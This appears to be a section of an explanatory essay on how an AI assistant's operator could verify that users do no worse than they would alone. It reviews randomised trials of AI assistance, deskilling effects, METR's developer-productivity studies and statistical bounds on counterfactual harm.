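Even a perfect measure of user benefit would not be enough to check individual rationality (IR), because the check also requires knowing how well the user would have done alone. In the models, the system learns this from the first user, but an assistant in use almost never gets this information. For example, once a programmer has accepted a suggestion, nobody finds out what they would have typed instead.

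People also differ, so a benchmark can be right on average and wrong for every user. If A is worth 10 to half of all users and 6 to the other half, its average value is 8. A recommendation worth 8 to everyone passes a check against that average, but it leaves each user in the first half worse off by 2.

The benchmark can also change as people use the assistant. Suppose someone can get 8 unaided, but after a year of relying on the assistant can get only 5. A recommendation worth 6 now passes the check, although it is worse than what they could once do alone. Because the promise becomes easier to keep as users lose skill, an operator has to say whether "alone" means users as they are now or as they would be if they had never had the assistant.

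### Trials from 2026

Randomised trials give the best evidence of how well people do without the assistant, because chance decides who gets help. Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three, with 1,222 participants in total, for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). Two of them used fraction problems, with GPT-5 as the assistant. In the second, 667 people first tried three easy problems alone. One group then solved eleven more with the assistant in a sidebar, and the other solved them without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three final problems.

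People who had lost the assistant solved 71% of these problems, against 77% for the others. The gap in the first experiment was wider, at 57% against 74%, but is less reliable because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants could pass this test if they had the assistant.

The assistant had the correct solution to every problem, so neither wrong advice nor exploration can explain the gap. The gap came mainly from the 61% of assisted participants who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one, although the groups had done about equally well at the start.

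People attempted the final problems minutes after losing the assistant, and they earned nothing extra for right answers. In *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You “Lazy And Dumb”?*, Health Nerd (2026) objects to press reports that took the result as proof of damage to people's minds. That is fair, because a drop in performance over the next few minutes may be gone by the next day.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to AI raised students' test scores, even a week later. The study gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Some were allowed to use AI and were given an account for the older GPT-4o. On a test straight afterwards, which everyone took unaided, students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they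 were still 3.9 points ahead, with the others averaging 50.0%. About 70% of those with access used AI. If access did nothing for the rest, the immediate gain for users was about 10 points.

The two trials are more consistent than their main results make them appear. Students who had AI explain things kept their gains, while the gains of those who had it write for them faded. In the fractions experiments, most people used the assistant to avoid practicing the skills that the final problems tested. The same assistant can therefore make one user better at working alone and another worse, depending on how they use it.

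Task scores may also miss part of what people get without AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most of them used AI mainly for productivity. The longer break reduced loneliness (p = 0.03), and the difference persisted two weeks after people resumed using AI. People who took the longer break also met more people in person, and some described asking others for help they would otherwise have got from AI. So "acting alone" can mean asking a friend, and an operator that records only how well the task went will set the benchmark too low.

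Some recent trials, like most operators' A/B tests, have no unassisted group. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared two specialised agents with a plain chatbot in Google's health app from November 2025 to May 2026. It can show which assistant prepares patients better for a doctor's appointment, but not whether they would have prepared as well on their own.

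### What older models did for different people

Earlier trials are weak evidence of how good assistants are today, but they show how people with an assistant can end up no better off than people without one. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half got a GPT-4 business adviser through WhatsApp, and the trial ran from May to November 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The average effect on revenue and profit was too small to distinguish from zero.

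Otis and colleagues report that owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by just over 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they picked and how they carried it out. An auditor who read only the conversations could not have explained the losses. The split is weaker evidence than the overall average because it relies on smaller groups, but an operator that looked only at the average would have had no reason to investigate.

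In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

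When researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher for people without a chatbot. All groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly. Many users left out important symptoms, and many did not adopt the model's correct suggestions. Testing only the models would have put them far above the benchmark, even though their users were below it.

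*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied mathematics students using GPT-4. The trial took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without one, then scored 17% worse on a test. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, but its users' test scores were no different from those of students who had practised alone. An operator that measured only the benefit during practice would have preferred either chatbot to none.

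### Asking people whether the assistant helped

Asking users how they would have managed alone may not be a reliable substitute for running trials, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research organisation METR had sixteen programmers submit 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When allowed AI, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

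This result doesn't describe present tools. METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI now reduced the time taken by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the first study (with a range of uncertainty from 38% less time to 9% more), and by 4% for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

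METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because it had become hard to observe how well programmers do without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. People who gain most from an assistant are the least willing to work without it, so a trial of volunteers is likely to underestimate the average benefit.

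In a METR survey from May 2026, people's median estimates were that AI had made them about three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains were this large. One is that its own staff, who knew how wrong the programmers in the first study had been, reported the smallest change in value of any group.

In the study by Contractor and Reyes, students who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while those without access overestimated it. But in the Turkish school, students who had used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. An operator can't tell in advance which case applies to its own users, so their opinions can't replace a comparison of how they do with and without the assistant.

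### Which losses come from exploration

None of these trials compares an assistant that explores with one that doesn't. The losses they found came from the assistant's mistakes, from users misunderstanding it or leaving things out, or from users no longer practising, rather than from exploration. An operator whose users do worse with the assistant than alone could therefore stop exploring entirely and still break its promise to leave no one worse off.

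Finding out whether exploration or something else causes harm requires comparing three groups. Suppose people average 8 without the assistant, 8.5 with a version that never explores and 8.37 with one that does. Exploration then lowers their average by 0.13, but they still do better on average than they would alone. If the average with the version that never explores were only 7.5, and exploration lowered it by the same 0.13, most of the harm would come from something other than exploration.

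If one recommendation in thirty is exploratory and each of these loses 4 on average, as B does when A is worth 8, the average loss is 0.13. A loss that small would be hard to detect. If individual results typically vary by 3, a standard test needs about 7,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding it, several times as many as any of the trials above had in total.

The operator has a much easier method because it knows which recommendations were exploratory. If it picked the users who received them at random, its records contain a randomised trial. It can compare those users directly with the others, looking for a difference of 4 instead of 0.13, and nine people in each group are enough. This measures how much users lose when the assistant explores instead of giving the best-looking recommendation, but it doesn't measure how either group would have done alone.

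### Withholding help at random

An operator can find out how well people do without the assistant by switching it off at random moments. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) develops this design for officials and experts who make the final decision themselves. They see the AI's recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. The analysis compares the decisions they make with the recommendation, the decisions they make without it, and the decisions the AI would have made on its own. It assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only by changing the decision.

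IR permits this experiment, since users without help still get the default option, but a strict fiduciary could not run it.

People adapt, which is the harder problem. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) distinguishes four effects, which some invented success rates illustrate.

| Earlier decisions | This decision | Success rate |
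|---|---|---|
| Never assisted | Unassisted | 60% |
| Never assisted | Assisted | 70% |
| Always assisted | Assisted | 66% |
| Always assisted | Unassisted | 52% |

The *immediate effect* of getting help for the first time is 70 − 60 = +10 points. The *habituation effect* of getting used to it is 66 − 70 = −4, perhaps because people check the advice less carefully. Their sum is the *global effect*, +6, which compares always having help with never having it. The *skilling effect*, the change in what people can do once the help is gone, is 52 − 60 = −8.

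Now suppose the operator withholds help from regular users in a few random cases. It compares 66% with 52% and finds that the assistant adds 14 points. That is accurate if "alone" means users as they are now, but the assistant adds only 6 points compared with never having had it. The other 8 points make up for skill that users lost because of the assistant. METR's later study may have this problem to some degree, since it also switched AI on and off between tasks for people who had come to depend on it.

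Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. They propose assigning some people to have help throughout, some to have none, and others to start or stop at different times. This design can estimate all four effects. It assumes that one person's help doesn't change another's decisions, which fails if colleagues share answers. It also assumes that the assistant stays the same during the trial, so Cursor, which releases a new model every few hours, would have to freeze a version for the participants. It is also becoming hard to recruit people for the group that never has help.

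It may be possible to put bounds on a new model's effect without a new trial. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) derives such bounds by assuming that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. Existing trials can refute this assumption if people did better with a wrong model in cases where another model was right. The fractions experiments are a reason for caution about this assumption, because correct answers helped people with the current problem but left them worse at the next ones.

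### Asking for the user's answer first

An assistant can also ask users what they would do before it gives any advice. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions, getting 600 right before they see the advice and 690 right after. They might have corrected 120 wrong answers and abandoned 30 right ones. By recording both answers to each question, the operator learns the number of losses as well as the net gain of 90, without denying anyone help.

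A person's first answer is a fair benchmark only if it is as good as the one they would have acted on alone. Someone who knows that help is coming may not try very hard, which makes the benchmark too low. Writing down an answer may also change how people treat the advice, such as by making them more attached to their own view. Somebody also has to find out which answer was right, which is feasible for a medical diagnosis that a later test can check, but not for a choice between two restaurants.

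### Why a trial can't count the people it harmed

A randomised trial gives each person either help or no help on a given occasion, so it can estimate the average result under each condition but not how each person's result would differ between them. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website with a 50% click rate under both its old and new designs. The new design may have affected nobody, or it may have led everyone who would not have clicked to click and stopped everyone who would have.

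For outcomes that are either good or bad, Kallus works out exactly how much the averages reveal. If a share p₀ of people succeed alone and a share p₁ succeed with help, then

max(p₀ − p₁, 0) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

When 60% of people succeed alone and 70% succeed with help, the share harmed by the help could be anything from 0 to 30%. It is 0 if everyone who would have succeeded alone also succeeds with help, and 30% if everyone who failed with help would have succeeded alone. A larger trial makes the two averages more precise but does not narrow this range.

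Information about the users can narrow the range of possible values for the share harmed. Suppose half are beginners, whose success rate rises from 25% alone to 55% with the assistant, and half are experts, whose rate falls from 95% to 85%. The overall averages are still 60% and 70%. Between 0 and 25% of the beginners were harmed, and between 10% and 15% of the experts, so the share harmed overall is between 5% and 20%. The operator now knows that the assistant harms some experts, though not which ones. Kallus proves that the range shrinks to a single number only if, within each group, everybody has the same result under at least one of the two conditions, alone or with the assistant.

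A frequent user can serve as their own comparison. If the operator switches the assistant off at random for some of the user's tasks, it can estimate the user's average loss from having the assistant, subject to the problems with habit and skill above. A good estimate requires many tasks per person, and the first METR trial had only about 15 per programmer. Even with enough tasks, nobody can tell whether the assistant made the user's work on a particular task worse.

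### Limiting counterfactual harm

An action causes *counterfactual harm* when it leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows how to limit how often this happens in a system that helps people classify things, such as photographs or skin conditions. The system gives the person a shortlist of possible answers, and they must choose from it. It causes harm if they would have been right alone but are wrong with the list.

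Straitouri and colleagues first assume that if the right answer is on the list, shortening the list never turns a person's success into a failure. Under that assumption, the list can harm a person only when it leaves out the right answer and the person would have chosen that answer alone. Without anyone having to use the system, the operator can count such cases by collecting people's unaided answers and checking them against the lists the system would have shown.

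The operator then sets how long the lists are. With n unaided answers and a limit α on the frequency of harm, it chooses the shortest lists for which

(number of harmful cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 answers and a limit of 5%, the lists may leave out the right answer in at most 49 cases where the person had found it. The guarantee holds on average for new cases that resemble the old ones.

No experiment can test the assumption, because nobody can make the same decision twice in the same state of mind. An experiment can test the weaker assumption that shortening a list that contains the right answer doesn't lower people's success rate on average, but this gives only a range for the frequency of harm. Suppose that someone working alone gets 77 of 100 images right. The lists leave out the right answer in 3 of these 77 and include it in 18 of the 23 that the person got wrong. At least 3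 cases are therefore harmful. The person may also lose some cases where the right answer is on the list, but under the weaker assumption these losses can't outnumber the gains, which are at most 18. The frequency of harm is therefore between 3% and 21%.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on noisy photographs, using over 32,000 unaided answers from 145 people. Every system that shortened the lists caused some harm, and the systems with the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm. An operator therefore has to choose between helping people as much as possible on average and rarely spoiling a right answer. The limit applies to average harm across all cases, so one group could suffer most of it.

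Later work protects correct answers that a user proposes during a conversation. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) covers a single exchange, in which the person lists possible answers and the AI returns a revised list. If the person's list includes the correct answer, the AI may drop that answer only with a small probability. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends this to longer conversations and lets users decide what counts as having had the right answer, such as proposing it once or proposing it twice in a row. The system adjusts its lists over time to keep the share of failures below a chosen limit. This guarantee requires no assumptions about how people behave.

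It requires someone to reveal the right answer after every conversation. It also covers only what is on the AI's list, so a person can still be talked into choosing a wrong answer when the right one is on the list. If a user's skill declines, they propose fewer right answers, so the system has fewer to protect and the limit becomes easier to meet.

Counting harmed people can also mislead an operator that compares each new version with the last. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this with three invented ways of treating latent tuberculosis, scoring outcomes from 1 for death to 6 for a full cure without side effects.

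| Treatment | Possible outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (chance 1/6) or 4 (chance 5/6) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 or 5 (equal chances) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 (chance 5/6) or 6 (chance 1/6) | 3.5 |

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. So an operator that approved each new version of an assistant because it helped at least as many users as it harmed could end up with one that leaves most users worse off than having no assistant.

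Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average outcomes instead. A trial can measure these averages, and comparing them can't produce a cycle like this. But IR compares expected rewards, which a trial can estimate only for groups of similar people, and within a group, one person's gain still cancels another's loss.
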